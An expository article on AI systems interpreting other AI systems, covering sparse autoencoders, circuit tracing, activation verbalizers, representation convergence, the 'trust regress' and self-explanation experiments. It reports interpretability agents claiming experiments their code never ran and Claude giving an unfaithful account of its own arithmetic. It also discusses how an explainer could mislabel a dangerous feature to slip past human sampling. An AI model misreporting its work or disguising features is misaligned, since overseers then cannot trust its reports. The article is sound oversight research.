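# AI Systems as Interpreters of Other AI Systems

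## What it means for one AI system to interpret another

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic training procedure sets these numbers, so the people who build a network can look up every one and still be unable to say how the network reached an answer. The numbers are unlabelled, and there are too many to read one at a time. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an overview by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a language model performs billions of computations for every word it writes.

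Since 2023, researchers have used language models for a growing share of this interpretive work. This raises the questions of whether an AI system can understand another AI system more easily than a person can, and how good the work is when AI systems do it or build the tools for it. The target model is the model whose workings need explaining, and the explainer model produces the explanation. The explainer may be a copy of the target or a different model.

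### The parts of a network, seen through one sentence

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent language model continues with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, arrives at that word. This small example can introduce most of the field's vocabulary.

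The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is a single number.

A neural network usually has no single neuron for a concept such as Texas, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established for large language models. Either way, researchers have largely turned from neurons to features. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something, such as a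 topic or a grammatical role. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that strengthening or weakening the feature should change the model's behaviour in the corresponding way.

The usual instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. It takes an activation h and rewrites it as h ≈ Dz, where D is a dictionary with many more directions than h has numbers, and z gives the amount of each direction to use. In the standard version, training minimises

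‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term grows when the reconstruction is poor. The second grows with the total amount of dictionary entries in use, so minimizing it pushes most of the amounts to zero. λ sets the balance between the two. The result is a short list of active but unnamed features for each token. Someone has to look at texts on which a feature is active and decide what it represents. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE with 30 million features, called a cross-layer transcoder, which learns to reproduce what the model's neurons compute.

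On the Dallas sentence, researchers found groups of features for Dallas, Texas, the idea of a capital, and saying "Austin". The Dallas features strengthen the Texas features, which combine with the capital features to favour "Austin" as the next word. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, as these do.

A circuit diagram is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the model. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers Austin. A researcher runs the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", copies one activation from that run into the Dallas run, and the answer changes to Sacramento. The copied activation must have carried information about the state. Steering, a related technique, adds a chosen direction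 to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from the Oakland sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

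This took a good deal of human labour, because the researchers read example texts, named features and sorted them into groups by hand. Anthropic estimates that a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort, and even then the method captures only a fraction of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues reached a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A post on the forum LessWrong about the same Dallas example, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes how its writer printed out activations and annotated them by hand over several days.

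### Four jobs an AI system can do

There are four places in this process where an AI system can take over.

- It can label components. A person gathers the data, for instance the texts on which a feature is active, and a language model writes a description.
- It can choose and run experiments. Researchers call a language model that does this with a set of tools an interpretability agent.
- It can translate activations into text. This takes special training, after which the model accepts an activation as input and describes it in words; such a model is an activation verbalizer.
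- It can design a new tool, which people or other AI systems then use.

Labelling differs from experimenting in who decides what to look at next. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling as a process in which people define the experiments and a language model automates the analysis of the results. In each round, the paper's own agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses that would explain them, and requests further experiments, often on sentences it has composed itself. It stops when it commits to a final description.

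Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, gives a simpler case from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An agent can see only an artificial neuron's inputs and outputs. It tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", and notices that "car" produces the highest value. It might then try planes and boats to find out whether the neuron responds to transport in general or only to road transport. A labeller with a fixed set of texts cannot add new inputs, so it could not test boats if the texts contained none.

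The use of AI systems to interpret other AI systems began with labelling. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used one language model to explain the neurons of another, and the MIT group presented its agents in December of that year. A version that also handles images followed in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic researchers built agents to audit models for alignment problems, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. By 2026 several groups had trained models, including natural language autoencoders, to put activations into words, and work such as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had extended the use of agents from single components to circuits. Agents that design tools appeared in the same year, as did *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents can carry out research with sparse autoencoders on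 their own.

### Four meanings of "easier"

People who say that AI can understand AI more easily may mean any of four things: AI is cheaper and faster than people, AI is more accurate than people, a model is more accurate about itself than about other models, or AI can use descriptions people cannot follow. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, an AI labeller could cost a thousandth as much as a person and still be less accurate.

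Cost and speed are the simplest to judge. At one minute each, 250 people would need a full working year to name 30 million features, so at that scale the practical alternative to a machine's label is often no label. A proper comparison counts the money and hours spent per component at a fixed standard of quality, including the time people spend checking, which can be substantial. Barez and colleagues point out that when a single explainer model labels everything, its systematic errors spread to every feature it analyses, whereas human investigators are at least somewhat independent of each other.

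To show that AI is more accurate than people, an experimenter would give a person and an AI system the same component and the same data, then score both descriptions against something independent of either. That could be the component's activations on new text, the effect of an intervention, or a known right answer. Known answers are rare in real networks because nobody wrote the functions that training produced. The MIT group avoided this problem by building FIND, a benchmark of artificial functions whose workings they knew. Gordon reports that their agents did better than earlier automated methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. Those agents date from 2023, so we can infer little about current models from their score, but the benchmark's design remains useful.

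Many other tests use human experts' published explanations as the answer key. Such a test can show that an AI system comes close to the experts but not that it is better, because a description that improved on the published one would count as a mistake. Haklay and colleagues found cases in which their system's interpretation was more accurate than the one in the literature.

Privileged access is the idea that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. In the version that Barez and colleagues set out, a model with suitable prompting or training can draw on internal variables that nobody could reliably recover from its outward behaviour. A good self-explanation does not establish this, because the model may simply be good at explaining models. Testing for privileged access requires a crossed comparison, in which models A and B each explain both A and B from the same outside evidence. If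 A is only the stronger explainer, it should win on both targets by similar margins. If the models have privileged access, A's lead should be larger when A is the target, and B should close the gap or overtake A when B is the target. The question is harder to frame for activation verbalizers. Developers typically make them by further training a copy of the target, and whether the result still counts as the same model is partly a matter of definition.

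The claim about descriptions that people cannot follow starts from the possibility that networks use concepts for which there is no human word. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and deliberately do not require that people be able to name it. They also note that researchers have explored such unnamed concepts very little. An AI reader might handle one using a page of conditions and exceptions, or a string of numbers, that a person could not follow. To measure how much an explanation helps human readers, the survey proposes taking the share of their predictions about the target's behaviour that are correct with the explanation and subtracting the share that are correct without it. An experimenter could apply this measure once to people and once to AI systems. A clear gain for the AI systems and none for the people would support the claim. That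 result would also pose a problem for human oversight of AI, because people would have to rely on the AI reader to tell them what the description means.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it makes sense to its reader, and faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. It can easily be one without the other, as an example from Anthropic shows. When a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59 to get 95, it describes the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. Researchers who traced the computation found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. The school method also gives 95, but the model did not use it. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text that people wrote, but had to learn to do them without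 such guidance.

A confabulation is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the activations. Language models are prone to confabulation because, as Barez and colleagues observe, they are trained to produce fluent and knowledgeable text rather than to report their internal computation accurately. The same is true when they explain another model, since an explainer can produce a sensible sentence about any feature, including one it has misread. A person can't easily inspect how the explainer arrived at that sentence because, as Gordon remarks, explainer models are black boxes themselves.

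How reasonable an explanation sounds does not help much in judging whether it is correct. Most people would guess, before any experiment, that a model completes the Dallas sentence by placing Dallas in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. They would guess the same about a model that had simply memorised the sentence, because it would give the same answer. The swap to California separates the two cases, because a purely memorised answer would have stayed at Austin. The two-step explanation is still only partly right, since Lindsey and colleagues found that shortcut reasoning exists in the model alongside the two-step route.

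Human explanations can fail in the same way, so agreement with experts is weaker evidence than it seems. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and earlier researchers had described one in a small model, Pythia-160M, as a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked this head on 150 passages of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An explainer that had written "previous-token head" would still have agreed with the published account. It might also have given that answer without doing any research, since the team found signs that the model behind their agent had memorised the published findings on at least one task.

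Two kinds of check assess faithfulness more directly. The first uses the description to predict the component's activations, or the model's output, on inputs the explainer has not seen. This catches careless labels, but a description can predict well by identifying something that only correlates with the real cause. The second intervenes on the model. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own. In practice, small circuits seldom pass both tests cleanly. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

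Almost any intervention result will fit a vague enough description, so whoever runs the intervention should also settle on a description before seeing the result. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before they measured what their interventions did. An agent that writes its description after seeing all the results may have fitted the words to them, so a fair test of that description needs fresh experiments.

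## Arguments for and against AI being the better reader of AI

The simplest argument for giving interpretation to AI systems is that AI labour can be expanded faster than human labour. Large models contain millions of features, and larger ones probably contain more. The supply of people who can name features grows slowly because each of them needs training and a salary, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies of an explainer model at once. If the copies work well enough, only AI labour can keep up with the number of features. Barez and colleagues point out that this argument assumes manual analysis is what holds the field back.

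Early evidence supports the claim about standards. In a 2024 workshop talk, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, Steinhardt presented a cheap set of open models that described neurons as well as humans do or slightly better. Each model had 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small for a language model. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, adds that interpretability suits research agents unusually well because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, the tools already exist, and an agent can test many of its claims by intervening on the target model.

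AI can therefore produce far more interpretation than people can, but it is less clear whether anyone can use it all. Tan thinks that by 2025 agents could already run interpretability experiments on request, and that the bottleneck had moved to reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it. If a person has to check every result, the time people have for checking again limits how much interpretation is usable. Tan concludes that automation will not advance interpretability until researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and his group is building an agent to do this.

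### A copy of the target

A second argument is that a copy of the target starts out with much of the decoding ability that an outside model would have to learn. An explainer has to work out what a list of numbers means, and the target's later layers already take such activations as input and turn them into suitable words. Barez and colleagues report that a copy of the target usually makes a better activation verbalizer than another model does. They take this as a sign that training a verbalizer brings out an ability the model already has.

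The human brain is a counterexample. Everything a person thinks depends on neurons, yet nobody discovered neurons by introspection. People recognise a friend's face at once but cannot describe the computation behind it. Being able to use a representation does not imply being able to report on it, so the argument needs a further premise linking the two abilities. Claude said it carried the 1 when explaining how it had added two numbers, although its internal computation worked differently, which suggests that language models can lack this link too.

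Results from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) allow a rough test of how well a model reads its own activations, and they show that an untrained copy recovers very little. The researchers asked questions about short texts that a target model had processed, and gave the explainer only an activation from the target, not the text. They scored answers by similarity in meaning to the correct ones, where higher is better. Two older methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert the activation into a prompt and have the same model describe it without extra training. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored about −0.19 with one of these methods and −0.20 with the other when reading its own activations. After training, it scored 0.34.

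After training, readers that were copies of the target had only a slight advantage. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.379 on its own activations, and the smaller Qwen model scored 0.369 on the same activations. Self-reading scored higher for most targets, but the researchers call the two largely comparable. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.388 on Llama's activations, slightly above Llama itself. On this task, the reader's size and training seem to matter at least as much as its similarity to the target. However, the task measures only how much of a text the reader can recover from an activation, and a reader could do that well without knowing how the target uses the information. More direct experiments on self-explanation have given mixed results, according to Barez and colleagues.

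### Whether different networks converge

If unrelated networks arrived at the same representations, any capable model would have the same advantage in interpreting another model as a copy of that model would. The weak form of this universality hypothesis holds that networks develop similar algorithms, possibly encoded in different ways, while the strong form holds that the representations themselves converge. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, and much less support for the strong form.

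The best-known statement of the strong form is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). They found that larger vision and language models measure the distance between data points in more similar ways. They proposed that networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms. Applied to interpretation, the argument is that the explainer and the target have both converged on this model, so the explainer can use its own representations to interpret the target's.

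Even if the hypothesis were true, it would not obviously favour AI over people, because human brains could also form representations that reflect reality. But people have no way to feed an activation into their own brains.

Much of the evidence depends on a score called mutual k-nearest neighbours. Two models process the same n items, such as sentences or photographs with their captions. For each item i, the researcher lists the k items that model A places closest to it, N_A(i), does the same for model B, and measures how far the lists overlap:

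score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Identical neighbourhoods give 1. Other scores, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items, including their sizes.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two features of large models inflate these scores. Wide networks, which use longer lists of numbers, get a positive CKA even when they have nothing in common. Deep networks score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers give more chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled how items in one model are paired with items in the other, repeated the search for the best match many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the convergence in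 whole-pattern scores largely disappeared. Agreement remained about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison mixed up the scale of the structure with whether exact distances count. They built a large-scale score that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single network with the smallest possible total length of links, then measures the share of links that two models have in common. This score also tended to rise with model capability after the same correction. When they required the distances to match as well, the trend flattened. Models therefore seem to be converging on which things are related, at both small and large scales, and much less on how closely they are related.

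Another challenge is that the original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and texts. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, two models may agree because the collection has no closer match. In a large one, a vision model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. Image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. This matters less when one language model reads another, because agreement between models of the same kind held steady as the collection grew.

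*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. It divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. An explainer's own representations may therefore be a decent guide to what the target has taken in but a poor one to how it turns this into an answer, which is often what people most want to know. The early agreement is somewhat suspect, because in a separate comparison randomly initialised models scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Width is less likely to explain the later fall, because a model normally keeps the same width throughout its layers.

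Another objection is philosophical. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose every wolf in a set of photographs stands on snow. A model that responds to wolves and a model that responds to snow would group the photographs identically, so a score based on what varies together cannot tell the two apart. An explainer could therefore match the target's groupings and still attach the wrong meaning to them.

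Language models are similar enough for one to learn to read another, but not without help. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a single Qwen model read activations from the Llama, Gemma and Yi families through an adapter, a small network that translates the target's activations into a form the reader can use. Each target, and each layer of it, needs its own adapter. When the researchers kept a reader trained on a different target and trained only a new adapter for Llama, it scored 0.346, compared with 0.369 after full training. This is useful evidence that the models share some structure, though they are still far from having a common language.

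### Training a reader directly

Machine learning works best where examples are plentiful and the answers are easy to check. Researchers can collect almost unlimited examples of this kind from a target model by recording its activations together with what it did next. People cannot learn from millions of lists of numbers. The training data for *Universal Activation Verbalizer* included 950,000 questions with answers, and a person who spent one minute on each would need about eight working years to read them all. On this argument, a specially trained AI reader should overtake people, whether or not it is a copy of the target.

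*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the case most fully. It proposes choosing a task that requires knowledge of a network's internal structure, such as predicting the results of interventions, and training an assistant on it with a lot of data. According to the post, the assistant would be "likely superhuman" at understanding a particular model. Its main example comes from *Predictive Concept Decoders*, in which Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a two-part system. An encoder compresses activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the target's behaviour from this list alone. Concept quality and performance on practical tasks both improved with more data. *Activation Oracles* describes a related method as teaching a language model to accept its own activations as a new kind of input.

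The weak premise is that success on the training task requires understanding. A reader learns whatever raises its score, and some of that has nothing to do with the target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* found that a trained reader without access to the activation still did much better than an untrained model on questions that called for judgement or classification, apparently because it had learned what the answers usually look like. It did much worse on specific facts, where it needed the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the reader could have learned from the target's input text.

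In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) prefers systems that state and test explicit hypotheses about the target, and let people intervene, over systems that only learn a mapping from activations to language. Other people can try to refute a stated hypothesis, though a learned mapping may pick up patterns that nobody would think to propose.

### Descriptions too long for a person

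Some of what a network does may have no description that is both short and accurate. A language model can work with a description hundreds of pages long, far more than a person can keep in mind, so it might understand a mechanism that no person could. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which develops tools for AI readers, anticipates "potentially superhuman interpretation of complex data" but leaves open how well such tools would serve people.

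Two main proposals aim to spare people from having to trust what such a system says. In one, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model should gradually teach people its concepts through conversation, based on its estimate of what each person already understands. They accept that this is less suitable for high-stakes work with models that may be deceptive, since it relies on the model's cooperation.

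*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes making readability part of the assistant's training. The assistant either has to pass its findings through a list that people can inspect, or earns a reward when its answers help people perform better. But a short list leaves out whatever does not fit, so people may see only part of what the assistant has learned. The post also suggests that a language model could replace the person during training, and explanations that suit that model might not suit people.

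So the argument from length gives a reason to expect AI systems to predict other AI systems better than people can, but not to expect people to oversee them better.

### Shared blind spots and human concepts

An explainer's similarity to its target should help it interpret the target, but may also lead it to make the same mistakes. Suppose a target has a single feature for two medicines with similar names because it treats them as one. An explainer with the same confusion, given the texts that activate the feature, would label it with one medicine's name without flagging the error.

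It is hard to say how often this happens. Usama and Chang found that, except in mathematics, models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This fits the worry that a second model is least independent on the problems where it is most needed. But pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar representations than pairs that gave the same answer, so similar representations do not reliably produce the same error.

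A related objection is that language models learn from human text and describe things in human words. If a target uses a concept that has no name, the explainer is likely to report the nearest familiar one. For example, the findings of Koepke and colleagues suggest that an explainer trained only on text might correctly label a vision model's feature as "cars" but miss the distinction of pose that the feature tracks.

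People also bring human concepts to the work, so this objection does little to show that they would read the target better than an AI would. It mainly concerns how good AI explanations can be in absolute terms. The objection about shared errors weakens the case for AI more, because a person is less likely to share the target's confusions. It also reveals a conflict within that case, since the same similarity that may make a close copy of the target the best available reader may also make it a poor independent check.

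### Who checks the interpreter?

Tan concedes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate his group's evaluation agent. This is an instance of a general problem called the trust regress. People should rely on an explanation only if they have grounds for thinking its source is reliable. If the source is a neural network, and people can understand neural networks only with the help of an AI explainer, they need a second explainer to judge the first, a third to judge the second, and so on. They cannot assume the first is sound, because an untrustworthy explainer could mislead them.

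The regress arises only if trusting an explainer requires understanding how it works. People trust a thermometer after checking its readings, though most could not say how it works. They can similarly check an explanation without looking inside the explainer, by using the explanation to predict what the target will do on new inputs or under intervention. For models that explain themselves, Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether interventions have the effects that the explanation implies, whether other interpretability methods agree, whether the explanation stays the same when someone rewords or repeats the question, and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

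Such tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try, so an explanation can predict the target's behaviour on a thousand ordinary inputs and fail on a rare one. Claims that something is absent are even harder to test, and Barez and colleagues hold that a model's self-report cannot establish that it has no hidden objective. Testing at scale also means having AI agents run the tests, and a person or another system still has to read their code. Tan describes agents that claimed to have switched off components to see what changed, when their code contained no such experiment.

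Another reply is to use a weaker explainer that people have better reason to trust, for instance because it is small enough to study closely. The explainer may not need to be as capable as the model it reads. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen reader got its best score on the largest target, a Yi model with 34 billion parameters. But larger readers did better on the same target. On Llama's activations, the score rose from 0.323 with a 0.6-billion-parameter reader to 0.388 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The questions also covered passages of at most 64 tokens, and a small reader might well lack the concepts to describe a sophisticated plan. Using a weaker explainer shortens the regress, but weakness doesn't make a model accurate, so people still need separate grounds for trusting it.

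The remaining reply is to use several independent methods. If three methods each miss a given problem one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand if their failures are unrelated, but one time in ten if they fail for the same reason. For explainers that learned from much the same text, or that work from the same sparse autoencoder, the rate is somewhere in between. Disagreement still shows that at least one method is wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret without some measure of how independent the methods are.

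### Proposed guardrails

Barez and colleagues treat these problems as both technical and governance issues. They are concerned that one explainer's errors can spread to everything it labels, and that automation removes the common sense, specialist knowledge and scepticism that people bring. Polished reports may lead researchers to trust results too readily, especially since language models may report mainly positive findings or tell users what they seem to want to hear. Feedback loops are also a risk. If automated interpretability helps improve the models that later do the interpreting, scores can rise without any gain in understanding.

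They propose five layers of protection:

1. Human experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5%, across different types of feature and levels of difficulty. The experts do not know which explanations came from the random sample and which ones automated checks had flagged or other methods had verified.
2. The system generates each explanation several times, with different settings or explainer models, and sends inconsistent ones for review. It also tests a fraction of them by intervention and records how many fail.
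3. Auditors build test cases designed to fool the system and see whether they succeed.
4. The system states how confident it is and reports estimated error rates with all its findings. Auditors measure its accuracy on features whose explanations are already known, for instance from earlier human analysis.
5. Regulators treat untested automated explanations as weak evidence, separate from findings that have passed human or causal checks. For safety-relevant uses they require reproducible results, and they re-evaluate earlier findings when the system or the target changes.

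People would also set the scope of an investigation, look into failures and make the final decisions. Barez and colleagues rate automated interpretability as medium in scalability and low in robustness to deception. They do not consider it a complete replacement for human judgement in high-stakes decisions.

The proposals address parts of the regress, but they have drawbacks. A 5% sample from a dictionary of 30 million features is 1.5 million explanations. A person who spent one minute on each would need more than twelve working years to review them, and a careful review takes longer than a minute. The fourth layer depends partly on earlier human analyses, which can be wrong, as happened with the supposed previous-token head in Pythia-160M.

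Barez and colleagues suggest that people could concentrate on features whose descriptions sound relevant to safety. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the explainer wrote those descriptions. If it gives a dangerous feature a harmless-sounding description, people using this approach will overlook the feature, and a 5% random sample has a 95% chance of missing it. The automated checks would then have to catch it.

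## Experiments on whether a model explains itself better than another model can

A test for privileged access requires a crossed comparison, which researchers can run by training both explainers. They first collect questions about model A with known answers, for instance by intervening on A and recording what happens. They then train a copy of A and a copy of B on these questions and answers, and compare how accurately the two copies answer questions that neither has seen. A full test repeats the procedure with B as the target.

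The results fill a two-by-two table. This one uses made-up numbers to show how to read it.

| Explainer | Accuracy on target A | Accuracy on target B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% |
| B | 60% | 58% |

In this example A explains both models better than B does, so anyone who wanted an explanation of B would do best to ask A. There is still a sign of privileged access, because A leads by 10 points when it explains itself and by only 2 when it explains B. A simple measure averages the lead that each model has when it is the target:

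self-advantage = ½ [(A on A − B on A) + (B on B − A on B)]

The result here is ½ [10 + (−2)] = 4 points. If A led by 10 points on both targets, the result would be zero. Each term in the sum compares two explainers on the same target, so one target being harder to explain than the other does not affect the result.

### Describing features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to give three kinds of explanation. The first is a description of the texts that activate a feature. The researchers took features of Llama-3.1-8B from sparse autoencoders, inserted each feature's direction into the explainer's input in place of a word, and trained the explainer to respond with this description. The training descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features with automatically generated labels.

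They trained five explainers. One was a copy of the target, and two were close relatives: Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, and a version of the target trained further to follow instructions. The other two were Llama-3.1-70B, a more capable model with almost nine times as many parameters, and Qwen3-8B, a model from another developer. For these last two, they added a linear map that converts the target's activations into the explainer's format.

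Li and colleagues also used two baselines. One reuses the description of the most similar feature in the training data. In the other, SelfIE, an untrained copy of the target describes the direction.

The main test used 1,550 features that the explainers had not seen. A language model judged how closely each description matched the one in Neuronpedia. A harder test used whole activations, although the explainers had trained only on features. Whole activations have no reference descriptions, so a second model used the explainer's description to predict how strongly the activation's direction would be present at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. The table shows all scores multiplied by 100. Similarity is the correlation between the explainer's and the target's activation patterns for the same features.

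| Explainer | Similarity to target | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.7 | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 88.6 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3 | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Most similar training feature | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE (untrained copy) | same model | 40.1 | 43.3 |

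Although the 70-billion-parameter model was more capable, the self-explainer beat it on both of these tests and on a third, which used differences between pairs of activations. The two tied when the researchers scored the new features by correlation.

Another model can sometimes explain a target as well as the target explains itself, or better. In the original experiment, Llama-3-8B did just as well as the target. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, an instruction-trained version of Gemma scored 57.1, the target itself scored 43.5, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Close relatives of the target seem to share the advantage, and a relative with useful extra training can do better than an exact copy.

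Scores generally rose with similarity to the target, and an experiment with the 70-billion-parameter model suggests that similarity was at least part of the cause. For the scores in the table, the researchers first trained a linear map to turn the target's activations into the larger model's activations for the same text. When they started from a random map instead, the score fell from 74.1 to 63.9 on new features and from 33.8 to 12.6 on whole activations. The explainer was the same model in both cases, so its general ability cannot account for the difference.

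Qwen came within six points of the self-explainer on new features, even though its activations had almost nothing in common with the target's. It did far worse on whole activations, where even the untrained copy of the target scored twice as high as Qwen.

The reference descriptions were unreliable. Li and colleagues examined 100 of the self-explainer's descriptions that the judge had scored at zero, and attributed only about 27% of these failures to mistakes by the explainer and 43.5% to faulty Neuronpedia labels. Bad labels probably lower every explainer's score, so they affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between explainers.

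The self-explainer also needed much less training data. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set, it scored about 54 on new features. This was 71% of its final score and slightly below what the lookup baseline achieved with all the data. On the other three measures, it had already passed the baseline's final scores. With the same amount of data, Qwen scored only about 25 on new features, or 35% of its final score. The gap between the two explainers on new features shrank from roughly 30 points to 6 as the data increased, which suggests that similarity to the target mainly helps an explainer when training data is limited.

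### Predicting the effects of a change

The feature experiment had only one target at a time, so it did not cover all four pairings of explainer and target. For the other two kinds of explanation, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to explain both themselves and each other.

The second kind concerns activation patching. The target model completes a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" by choosing from a list of countries, and the researchers copy in an activation from the same sentence about Rome. The explainer receives the sentence, the activation and where it goes. It has to predict whether the answer will change and, if so, to what.

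The third kind is about how a hint influences the target's answer. The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B". The explainer has to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and if so, to what. The table gives the percentage of predictions that got both parts right.

| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
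|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 |

Each model explained itself better than the other model did, on both tasks. By the measure above, the self-advantage is 8.4 points for patching and 16.2 for hints. Training was essential, since before it Qwen got only 5% of the patching questions and 9% of the hint questions right about itself. It predicted a change in 8.6% of the hint cases, although about half the answers did change.

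Li and colleagues also trained versions that never received the patched activation. Qwen's score on itself fell from 64.0 to 59.9 and Llama's from 48.6 to 45.2, but each still scored higher than the other model did with the activation. More than half of the lead remained, which casts doubt on the idea that a model explains itself better because it reads the activations better.

A likely explanation is that a copy of the target can often predict the target's answer by answering the question itself. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would say without the hint by considering the question without the hint, whereas Llama would tend to arrive at Llama's answer. This gives the copy an advantage over an outside model with the same training data, but it does not require the copy to observe its own workings.

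### Explanations that help someone else predict

All these explainers had special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied the explanations that ordinary models give for their answers. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient with a given profile has heart disease, and to explain each one. A second model, the predictor, saw the profile and the answer, then guessed what the first model would say about a patient who differed in at most two respects. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it.

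The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if a predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from fields including health, business and ethics, gains ranged from 11% to about 37%.

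A plausible explanation from any source might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also excluded predictors from either family.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
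| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than other models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but the advantage is small. An explanation from an unrelated model gave about nine-tenths of the benefit, presumably because models that agree on an answer often produce it for similar reasons.

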